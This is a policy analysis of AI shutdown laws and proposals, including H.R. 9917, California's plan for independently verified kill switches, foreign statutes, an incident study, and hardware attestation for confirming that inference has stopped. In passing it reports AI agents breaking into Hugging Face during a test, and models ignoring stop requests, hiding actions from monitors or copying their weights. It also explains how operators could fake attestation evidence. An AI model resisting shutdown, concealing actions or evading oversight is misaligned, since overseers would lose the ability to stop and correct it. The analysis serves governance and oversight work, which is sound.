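| Stop inference | The model's answers to everyone | The harness, the Monday order and payments the bank has accepted |
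| End user access | The model's answers to customers | The same, and the developer's own use of the model |
| Suspend one account, user or pattern of use | The model's answers to this agent | The same, and the agent could switch to another developer's model |
| Shut down the technology | Unclear, because the bill doesn't define it | Unclear |

The fourth capability presumably goes further than stopping inference, since the bill lists the two separately. It can't mean deleting the weights, because another clause requires the company to preserve them after an order. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so the binding rule could come three months before any guidance on how to follow it.

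When writing the rule, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Ted Lieu, press release, 2026) lists the ability to slow a model down among the bill's requirements, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider it. Leaving these measures optional seems to be a drafting mistake, because if hospitals depend on a model, officials are much more likely to need a way to disable one dangerous ability than a way to turn everything off.

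### Emergency orders and the government's audit

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
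- concealment by the technology of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it can require the company to use any of the four capabilities. The company must then preserve the weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. It must do all this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no direct access to developers' servers, so each company would carry out its own shutdown.

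Once the company confirms that it has complied, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This may be the bill's most valuable clause. Perez observes that none of the comparable duties in the EU's AI Act requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work on a model family, but the company took another six days to find and stop the last version. An auditor who had asked for a list of saved versions might have found it sooner.

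However, the clause lets the Secretary choose the method, so reviewing telemetry supplied by the company might be enough to satisfy it. It also sets no deadline for verification. The public might never learn the result. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company, but the bill doesn't require the report to include the audit's findings. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the evidence could reveal to attackers how the company protects its weights. But the government could publish the scope of the stop, the method of checking and the result without revealing those protections.

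A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The request fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Perez points out that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming service. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 also had no end date, so the bill would not fix that problem.

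### Fines, and no test beforehand

Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year from its models, or $100 million a day, could ignore an order and still keep four-fifths of that revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, which would probably deter it more than the fine.

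The bill doesn't require anyone to test the four capabilities before an emergency, so a hidden fault could last for years, as in an untested shutdown valve. It also reduces the incentive to look for such faults, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose an order arrives on 1 March, the stop command misses one data centre, and engineers fix the command on 20 March. The model would have kept running there for 19 days, and the company could argue that it owes nothing.

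The Secretary could probably deal with this by adding regular drills to the rule, since a company can hardly show that it maintains a capability it never tests. To avoid interrupting customers, the company could move traffic away from one data centre, then stop the model there while an inspector checked that all inference had ended. Because this would test only one data centre, the company would also need to show that the same command reaches the others.

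### The Hugging Face intrusion and Fable 5 under the bill

Ted Lieu's office claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face intrusion and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it is doubtful that the bill does so for either incident.

A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in ExploitGym, a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did during it is excluded. The government could reply that the exclusion protects experiments, and that the agents were no longer in one when they entered another company's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but OpenAI could rely on "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits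 to controlled environments. The sponsors evidently meant to cover the attack, and they could remove the doubt by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased internal model, though the sponsors' press release mentions only GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, OpenAI might not have been a covered entity for the internal model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI hadn't made that model available to anyone else, which would matter if the conditions for a covered entity apply to each model separately.

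The bill would not have shortened the attack, because nobody knew yet whose agents they were. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the internal model. An order between those dates could still have helped, because the audit would have given outsiders evidence that the model had stopped.

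Fable 5 is harder to fit into the definition. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, and nobody reported that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The government would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. That reading is possible, but it would make almost every successful jailbreak of a large model grounds for an emergency order. On a narrower reading, the Commerce Department would still have had to rely on export controls.

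### Companies that only release weights

A company that only publishes a model's weights would probably not be covered. It doesn't run the model for anyone, a download page isn't much like a programming interface or hosted service, and a free download earns no revenue. If the company also sells access to the model on its own servers, it could be covered, though an order could reach only the copies on those servers.

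When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, and so might try to include open releases. Covering the larger companies that host open models for customers might do more good, because they can stop the copies they run. Some of these companies may already qualify if they earn enough from one covered model.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants developers to install a kill switch but would let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The day before, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that senators thought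 none of the Senate's AI bills was moving.

Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could misuse. It would work well when a company wants to stop its model and needs the means, but it would not help when the company disagrees that there is a danger, as Anthropic did in June.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. This could allow the government to act before harm occurs, whereas H.R. 9917 requires an incident first. The government would also license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to risks they detect.

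The Stop Rogue AI Act covers AI agents inside an organisation's own network. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to include these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The standards would only be guidance for other companies.

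This bill would help the purchasing company more than H.R. 9917 would, because on a Sunday night the company needs an inventory and a working way to revoke credentials. Gottheimer's office announced the bill as introduced on 9 September, but a week later WLRN listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. WLRN also noted that the House would soon break until after the midterm elections, so none of these bills was likely to advance quickly.

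### Objections to a government shutdown power

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the switch could be misused, since the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The officials the Secretary must consult belong to the same administration. Outsiders already had no good way to tell whether the June directive was about security or about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Lieu responds that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. His bill improves on the June directive by listing the grounds for an order, requiring a report to Congress and specifying which court can review the order. But the company's models could be off for months before the court ruled.

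The vague triggers make misuse easier. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm, so an official who wanted to act against a company could probably find an incident that qualified. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the lowest rate of failure to comply with stop requests was 0.8%. At that rate, a covered model that received 100,000 stop requests a day from customers would fail to comply with 800 of them. If even one in a hundred of those failures counted as interference, the company would have eight covered incidents to report every day.

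Requiring serious harm for every trigger would solve this problem but force the government to wait until the harm occurred. A better approach would keep the low threshold for reports and mild measures and set a higher one for a full shutdown. The requirement that orders be proportionate may lead courts to make this distinction, but the bill could make it directly. Perez recommends that orders to infrastructure companies state their reasons, expire unless the government renews them, and specify the conditions for resuming operation. Adding these requirements to H.R. 9917 would make a politically motivated order easier to challenge.

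A shutdown can also disrupt people uninvolved in the incident. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under H.R. 9917 they would not, because the duty falls on companies with very large revenues from very large models. But a doctor's software could depend on one of those models and stop working if that model is shut down. Rule-writers must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but the Secretary only has to make an order proportionate to the incident. The bill doesn't mention the damage the order might do.

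Supporters argue that a reliable way to stop AI would make it easier to adopt. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. This is plausible for customers who control the shutdown themselves. But a customer who might lose service because of someone else's incident could reasonably see the shutdown mechanism as another risk, and would want the backup arrangements that the bill leaves optional.

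Computer Weekly quotes a critic, Marlin, as saying that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who want to steal it, fake an order or hold it for ransom. H.R. 9917 has no provision for authenticating orders. A forged email from the Secretary on a Sunday night could put a company in a difficult position, because ignoring a real order risks large fines. Signed orders and a phone line staffed at all hours would remove much of the danger at little cost.

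Marlin also argues that the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign models beyond the reach of any US order. This is true, so nobody should expect the bill to stop deliberate attackers. If the sponsors fix the exclusion for tests, it could still help when a large company's own model causes the trouble, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Shutdown laws in other countries

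Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

Perez notes that no public authority may use this button. It is for the person the deployer, or operator, assigns to oversee the system. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when they follow the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to discover the risk. The act doesn't define a safe state, so if it covered the purchasing agent at all, someone would have to decide whether the agent is in a safe state when its harness has stopped but a payment is still pending.

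In the EU, a national authority can require a company to withdraw or recall a system within at most 15 working days. The European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model and fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers may suit a product with a persistent fault, but 15 working days would have been far too long for an intrusion that lasted one weekend.

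Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so a company could receive a request it has no means to carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement such shutdowns.

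Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law in assigning responsibility for stopping AI systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

| Law or bill | Who decides on the stop | What has to stop | Status in early October 2026 |
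|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A large company's model, or access to it | In a House subcommittee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | A company's AI development | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | An advanced model sold in the US | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network it is | An agent's access | Announced on 9 September |
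| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The deployer's human overseer | A high-risk system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | An AI technology or service | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | The system | In force |

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. He looked for binding rules that let a public authority order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require the capacity for a halt to be built in. Only seven instruments had such a rule: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, the two Korean acts, Vietnam's law and a California act on labelling AI content. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others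 mostly restrict a service or its use. Under the California act, for example, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output.

The count depends partly on how one groups the laws. The forty include thirteen state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez's table combines in a single row. Counting them as one law would make the count seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials take a dangerous automated vehicle off the road. Existing law may therefore offer more ways to stop particular machines than the survey suggests.

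More importantly, he found that none of the seven specifies the order in which to stop the parts of a system, or fully sets out what to preserve and when operation may resume. None covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on. H.R. 9917 would require companies to preserve the weights and telemetry, but it otherwise has the same gaps.

### Perez's study of AI incidents

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. He started with 1,480 incidents from a May 2026 copy and set aside 80 to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. He settled the models' disagreements under rules he had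 registered beforehand, deciding some of the hard cases himself.

Perez counts only stops that interrupt the harm or the system's operation. He recorded no stop when a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only the remaining 32 were technical cutoffs that worked while the system was running, the closest thing to a kill switch. A law that only requires companies to build a switch would therefore leave out the institutions responsible for most of these stops.

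People probably stop harmful systems more often than the 80% figure implies. If a company catches a fault early and switches the system off, the incident may go unreported. The classification is also uncertain. The two models initially agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez reviewed 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen to include difficult ones, and changed the answer in five.

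His finding about missing legal authority needs more caution. He judged that 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop could have been stopped, but that somebody lacked the means or the authority. He classified 506 of these gaps as legal and 126 as technical. But he instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those 331, the legal share falls from 80% to about 58%.

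The balance reverses for agentic systems, with 30 technical gaps and only five legal ones. This supports laws that require companies to build the capacity to stop their systems, as H.R. 9917 would. But of those 30 systems, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents, so the study has little evidence about agents like the purchasing one. Perez found that a system resisted being stopped or corrected in only two of the 1,213 incidents. His copy of the database predates the Hugging Face intrusion.

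## California's plan for independently verified shutdown

California is considering a plan that, unlike H.R. 9917, would require companies' kill switches to be tested before an emergency. An outside body would keep checking that the largest developers can shut their models down, and state officials could order a shutdown if a company failed to act.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch requirement. He returned to the idea after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess whether several changes to AI law were feasible and likely to work. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an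 outside body. Another would place such bodies inside developers' offices. The order itself imposed no new duties on developers.

The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the advisers as Jason Goldman, formerly of Google and Twitter, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Most of them work on policy and governance, and the governor's office said they would also consult technical researchers.

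Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends requiring developers to demonstrate a working shutdown and giving the state the power to order one. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a story by Anadolu Agency, dates the report to 16 November. Newsom announced it two days later.

### What California law already provides

California's main law on frontier AI is SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. METR explains that the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and handle catastrophic risks, and that the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own commitments. But developers write those commitments themselves, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, faults the law for lacking verification. If a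 developer's framework promised to shut down any model within an hour, the state could fine the developer for breaking that promise, but nobody outside the company would have tested beforehand whether it could shut a model down that quickly.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the requirement covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It may therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although 700 agents took part.

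Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law. The two jobs overlap, but an auditor could confirm that a company had filed every document the law requires without checking whether its kill switch works. A California Assembly committee analysing an earlier proposal described verification organizations as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum.

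SB 813 lets developers hire a verification organization, or verifier, but doesn't require them to, and a company with an unreliable kill switch has the least reason to hire one. Neither law lets an official stop a model, and neither system is running yet. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for prospective verifiers, and until 1 December 2027 to finish the groundwork for the auditor registry.

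### Who would do what

The November plan would make verification compulsory for large frontier developers and add the power to order a stop.

| Party | Under the laws already signed | Under the November plan |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Certifies verifiers and registers auditors | Also sets minimum safety standards, can revoke a verifier's licence and can order a shutdown |
| The verifier | Works for developers that choose to hire one | Turns the state's standards into tests, assesses every large developer continuously and gives the state unredacted findings |
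| The developer | Publishes its own safety framework and has to follow it | Meets the state's standards and demonstrates that it can shut its models down |
| The courts | Have no shutdown orders to review | Review shutdown orders and can suspend them |

Legislators can require developers to be able to stop all inference promptly, but they can't easily specify a test for servers whose design changes every few months. The plan therefore leaves verifiers to write the test and revise it. Two verifiers might turn the same standard into tests of very different difficulty, so the state would have to compare the tests as well as the results.

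Under the proposal, a developer would need to prepare a complete plan with its cloud providers for containing a model. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article about the proposal in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, mentions halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Including the cloud providers makes sense because Anthropic needed Amazon to remove Fable 5 from Bedrock in June.

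Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, adds that developers would have to look for ways a shutdown might fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls. Marlin also raised this last risk in objecting to H.R. 9917, saying that criminals would try to steal the switch. Testing doesn't remove the danger, but it could let a verifier discover before a criminal does that one stolen password is enough to switch off a hospital's AI supplier.

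Wiblin also reports that the burden of proof would lie with the company. If it couldn't show that it complied, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of developing more models. This matters for shutdowns because the evidence is often incomplete. Under Zhu and Wang's method, a check without enough evidence is ruled "indeterminate". If the verifier had to prove a fault, the company could carry on after an indeterminate check. Putting the burden on the company would give it a strong reason to keep records that show whether it complied, such as a full list of saved versions of each model. Legislators would still have to limit what a company must prove, since no developer could show that nobody has stolen its weights.

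### When officials could order a stop

The developer would respond first. According to UA.News, officials could intervene if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Al Bayan and Wiblin both add the condition that the company is not already dealing with the danger.

The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

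Several of these terms improve on H.R. 9917, which sets no conditions for resuming service and does not address the damage an order might do. The least-restrictive rule is probably the most useful. If attackers were using a model through twenty accounts, the state would have to consider closing those accounts before it switched off the model for everyone. But officials may not know at first how many accounts the attackers have, and the attack would continue through any they missed. A sensible law would let officials start with a broad order and require them to narrow it within a day or two as they learned more.

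The trigger is the plan's weakest part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its scale, such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and legislators could reuse that definition. That bar is much higher than the 10 deaths or $100 million in H.R. 9917. A "serious risk" of losing control has no such measure. Losing control could mean anything from one agent ignoring a stop request during a test to a group of agents taking over a company's servers for a weekend. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned trade blog post, makes this criticism of both the state and federal proposals. It also criticizes the controls as untested, which is fair for now but a weak objection to a plan that would require tests.

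The power to order a stop would have made as little difference in the Hugging Face case as H.R. 9917, but the plan's reporting rules would have mattered more. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and the usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have had to report by 22 July, two days after it identified its agents and a week before it shut down the last version of its internal model. A verifier with access to the list of saved versions could have spent that week looking for that last version.

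Under these terms, officials would have needed compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe to issue the June order against Fable 5. Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of a narrow technique. The condition about company inaction was arguably met, because Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model. Anthropic could also have asked a court that weekend to suspend the order. It is doubtful that a judge could have assessed a jailbreak in two days, but a report from a verifier who already knew the model would have helped.

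### Who pays the verifier and who chooses it

Verification adds little if the verifier depends on the goodwill of the company it checks. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark. METR was not paid for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it still chose some of its wording with future invitations in mind. A verifier that depended on fees would face more pressure.

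Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying it $10 million a year, and finds that one client's shutdown command doesn't reach a data centre. If it reports this and the client moves to a more lenient competitor, the verifier loses half its income. The client doesn't have to threaten to leave, because the verifier's managers can work out the potential loss themselves, as can the staff member who decides whether to call the fault "serious" or "minor".

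The report suggests two remedies. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider having officials assign verifiers instead of letting companies choose their own. The second remedy seems much more effective. Revoking a licence is drastic, and officials will hesitate to do it if only three or four qualified organizations exist. Revocation also comes only after someone notices that a verifier was too lenient, which may be after the kill switch has failed. Assignment removes the motive for leniency, because a developer can't reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again.

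If officials assign verifiers, they could send a hostile one to a company the governor dislikes. Drawing the verifier by lot from qualified organizations, and keeping it in place for a fixed term of perhaps three years, would prevent both officials and the company from choosing or replacing a verifier to suit themselves. But so few organizations are qualified that the lot may often fall on one that has recently worked for the company or hopes to sell it something else.

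Developers would apparently still pay the fees, since the report proposes a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. The source of the money matters less once developers can't choose who receives it. The surcharge would make checking slightly more expensive, so at a hypothetical 5%, a developer with a $10 million fee would owe the state another $500,000. This would be harmless if the state decided how much checking a developer needs, but it would give developers a small reason to buy less if they decided for themselves.

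### What the verifier would be allowed to see

UA.News describes "sufficient access" to the models, while Wiblin describes full access to the people and information the evaluators need. Who decides what is sufficient or needed matters more than this difference. In August, OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could see, and the first batch of transcripts it gave them had large gaps.

To check a shutdown, a verifier has to see the list of saved versions, the records of which servers have loaded them, the accounts that can issue the stop command and the company's internal alerts. These matter more than access to the model. A verifier that could read the alerts might have questioned the 27 June decision to let ExploitGym continue, though it would have had the same misleading evidence and no power to stop the test.

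Requiring that the state receive unredacted findings would fix one weakness of the August investigation, in which OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The public might still see very little, and if the state published nothing, outsiders would have to trust the state instead of the company. A short public statement of which systems the verifier tested, when, and whether they stopped would reveal few secrets.

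Placing verifiers permanently inside a developer's offices, as Newsom's order suggested, would make access much easier. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for embedded outside evaluators, according to Wiblin. But the verifier's staff would work for years beside the people they are checking, who may be their next employers in such a small industry. Rotating the staff would reduce this conflict of interest a little.

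There may be too few qualified evaluators to carry out the plan. Wiblin, who wants it to succeed, concedes that there are not enough to examine every laboratory in depth. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days, a total of 18 person-days. A permanent team of five at a single developer would work about 1,150 person-days a year, roughly 64 times as many.

### Arguments over the plan

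The strongest argument for the plan concerns testing. A developer has good reason to build a kill switch, since it doesn't want its agents attacking other companies. It has less reason to test the switch thoroughly, because a test costs money, may interrupt customers and might show that the switch doesn't work. Even an honest company would benefit from an outsider with time to look for forgotten copies, such as the last version of OpenAI's internal model.

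Supporters also expect California to act before Congress does. Wiblin points out that the governor and the legislature broadly agree, and that companies couldn't easily escape the rules by moving, because the rules can cover any company that does business in the state. That reach is also one of the most likely grounds for a lawsuit. A California order could shut down servers in Texas that serve a customer in France, and a developer could argue that the state has no authority to regulate either. Wiblin also expects companies to bring free speech claims and to argue that the shutdown power denies them due process. The due process objection seems serious, because the order would take effect before the company had been heard. Requiring a first hearing within a few days would weaken the objection, and would burden the state little if its evidence was as compelling as the plan requires.

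Critics' wider worry about H.R. 9917, that it could be misused politically, applies to a state as much as to the federal government. In the week Newsom announced the report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks. The suit may be justified, but OpenAI could reasonably doubt the neutrality of a shutdown order from a state that was also suing it. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, according to CalMatters, and has used the plan to attack Donald Trump's record. The lawsuit and Newsom's likely candidacy don't make the plan a bad one, but they are reasons to want any shutdown order to be based on a verifier's findings.

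### What needs legislation

Almost everything new in the plan requires a new law. Until the legislature passes one, the state can't make developers hire verifiers, prove that their shutdown works or obey an emergency order. Legislators couldn't propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, so the plan went to them as recommendations without a bill.

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the plan. When Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not its most contested proposal, the authority to cap the computing power that companies devote to having AI develop AI.

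As Wiblin explains, a law that California passes in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. Legislators could pass it as an urgency measure, which takes effect the day the governor signs it, but this requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold slightly more than two-thirds of the seats, so a few doubtful members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. The governor could also call a special session, where a bill can pass by simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends.

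A law passed sooner might take effect before anyone could carry it out. If a special session ended on 31 January 2027, the new duties would begin around the start of May, when the agency's requirements for verifiers are due. Organizations would still have to apply, and the agency would have to examine them. The emergency power could start earlier because officials don't need a licensed verifier to issue an order, but at first they would order companies to use switches that no outsider had tested.

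### Copied weights and other companies' services

The plan deals with copied models mainly by trying to prevent the copying. Verifiers would check regularly that a model can't resist a shutdown or send parts of itself to other servers. According to Al Bayan, the plan acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers elsewhere is difficult to disable, and treats a full shutdown as a last resort.

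Such tests address only one way a developer can lose control of its weights. Thieves can steal weights without the model's help, so the security standards have to protect against theft. Open release is harder to address, and a bill would have to specify, as SB 1047 did, whether the shutdown duty covers only the copies the developer controls.

The plan would also have to settle what cloud providers must do for the state. A developer can arrange a shutdown in advance with the providers it pays, but it has no arrangement with the provider a thief chooses. A modest start would be to require every large provider to keep an emergency contact and to examine a particular account when it receives an authenticated request.

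The plan has less reach over third-party services. If California ordered a developer to stop the model behind the purchasing agent, the developer could cut the agent off within minutes and a verifier could confirm it, but payments the bank had already accepted would still go through. A verifier licensed to inspect the developer would have no right to inspect the bank's queue, and the developer wouldn't know the queue existed. The purchasing company does know, or could find out, so the most useful thing a bill could add is a duty to tell business customers immediately when a shutdown has cut off their agents, and at what time. The company could then check what the agent had left unfinished.

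## How an outsider could check that a model has stopped

California's plan would leave verifiers to write the tests for a shutdown. They would need a different test for each of the four things a company may mean by "shut down". Some of these tests already exist and cost almost nothing, while others depend on equipment that researchers have tried on only one chip.

### Sending requests from outside

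To check that users have no access, the verifier should send requests from accounts that ordinary customers opened earlier, because a developer that recognised the verifier's own accounts could block only those. It also needs many accounts. If 1% of accounts still work because a reseller missed the notice, the verifier would find no working account about 74% of the time if it tested 30 chosen at random, and 5% of the time if it tested 300.

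If the service still answers after the shutdown, the answers may come from an older model rather than the withdrawn one. To help tell which, the verifier can save the model's answers to some unusual questions before the shutdown, then ask the same questions afterward and compare the answers. The comparison gives only a hint, because related models often answer alike.

### What a chip can sign

To check whether inference has stopped, the verifier can start with the developer's records of which servers have loaded the model, but the developer could leave some servers out. The verifier could also use readings from a chip's built-in sensors. However, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that software under the operator's control collects these readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones.

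Attestation takes part of this record out of the operator's hands. It is a signed statement by the hardware about what software it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe NVIDIA's version, which works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can use it.
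2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads by computing a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the software. The server's main processor and the AI chip each report on their own part.
3. The verifier requests a report and sends a fresh random number with the request, so that the operator can't reply with an old report.
4. The AI chip signs its report with a key derived from its built-in identity.
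5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expected.

A customer, a regulator or a hired verifier can carry out the last step. NVIDIA made the technology generally available on its H100 chip in 2024 and has since extended it to newer chips, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

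A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started a particular program, but it covers only that chip. To confirm that no chip is running the model, a verifier would need a report from every chip that could run it, and the reports don't help the verifier find those chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't establish where a machine physically is.

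A missing report is also ambiguous, because the operator could have switched the chip off or only disconnected it from the verifier. To use attestation as evidence of a stop, the operator therefore has to keep the chip on and running a harmless program that the verifier knows.

The attested measurement describes only what the machine loaded at launch. An operator could attest a harmless program at noon, restart the chip with its protected mode off, run the model for an hour and switch back. The verifier should therefore request reports at random times and treat a missing one as a failed check. It should also confirm that the approved program can't load a model later. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest properties of large generative models themselves, using Intel and NVIDIA hardware, but its threat model excludes physical attacks.

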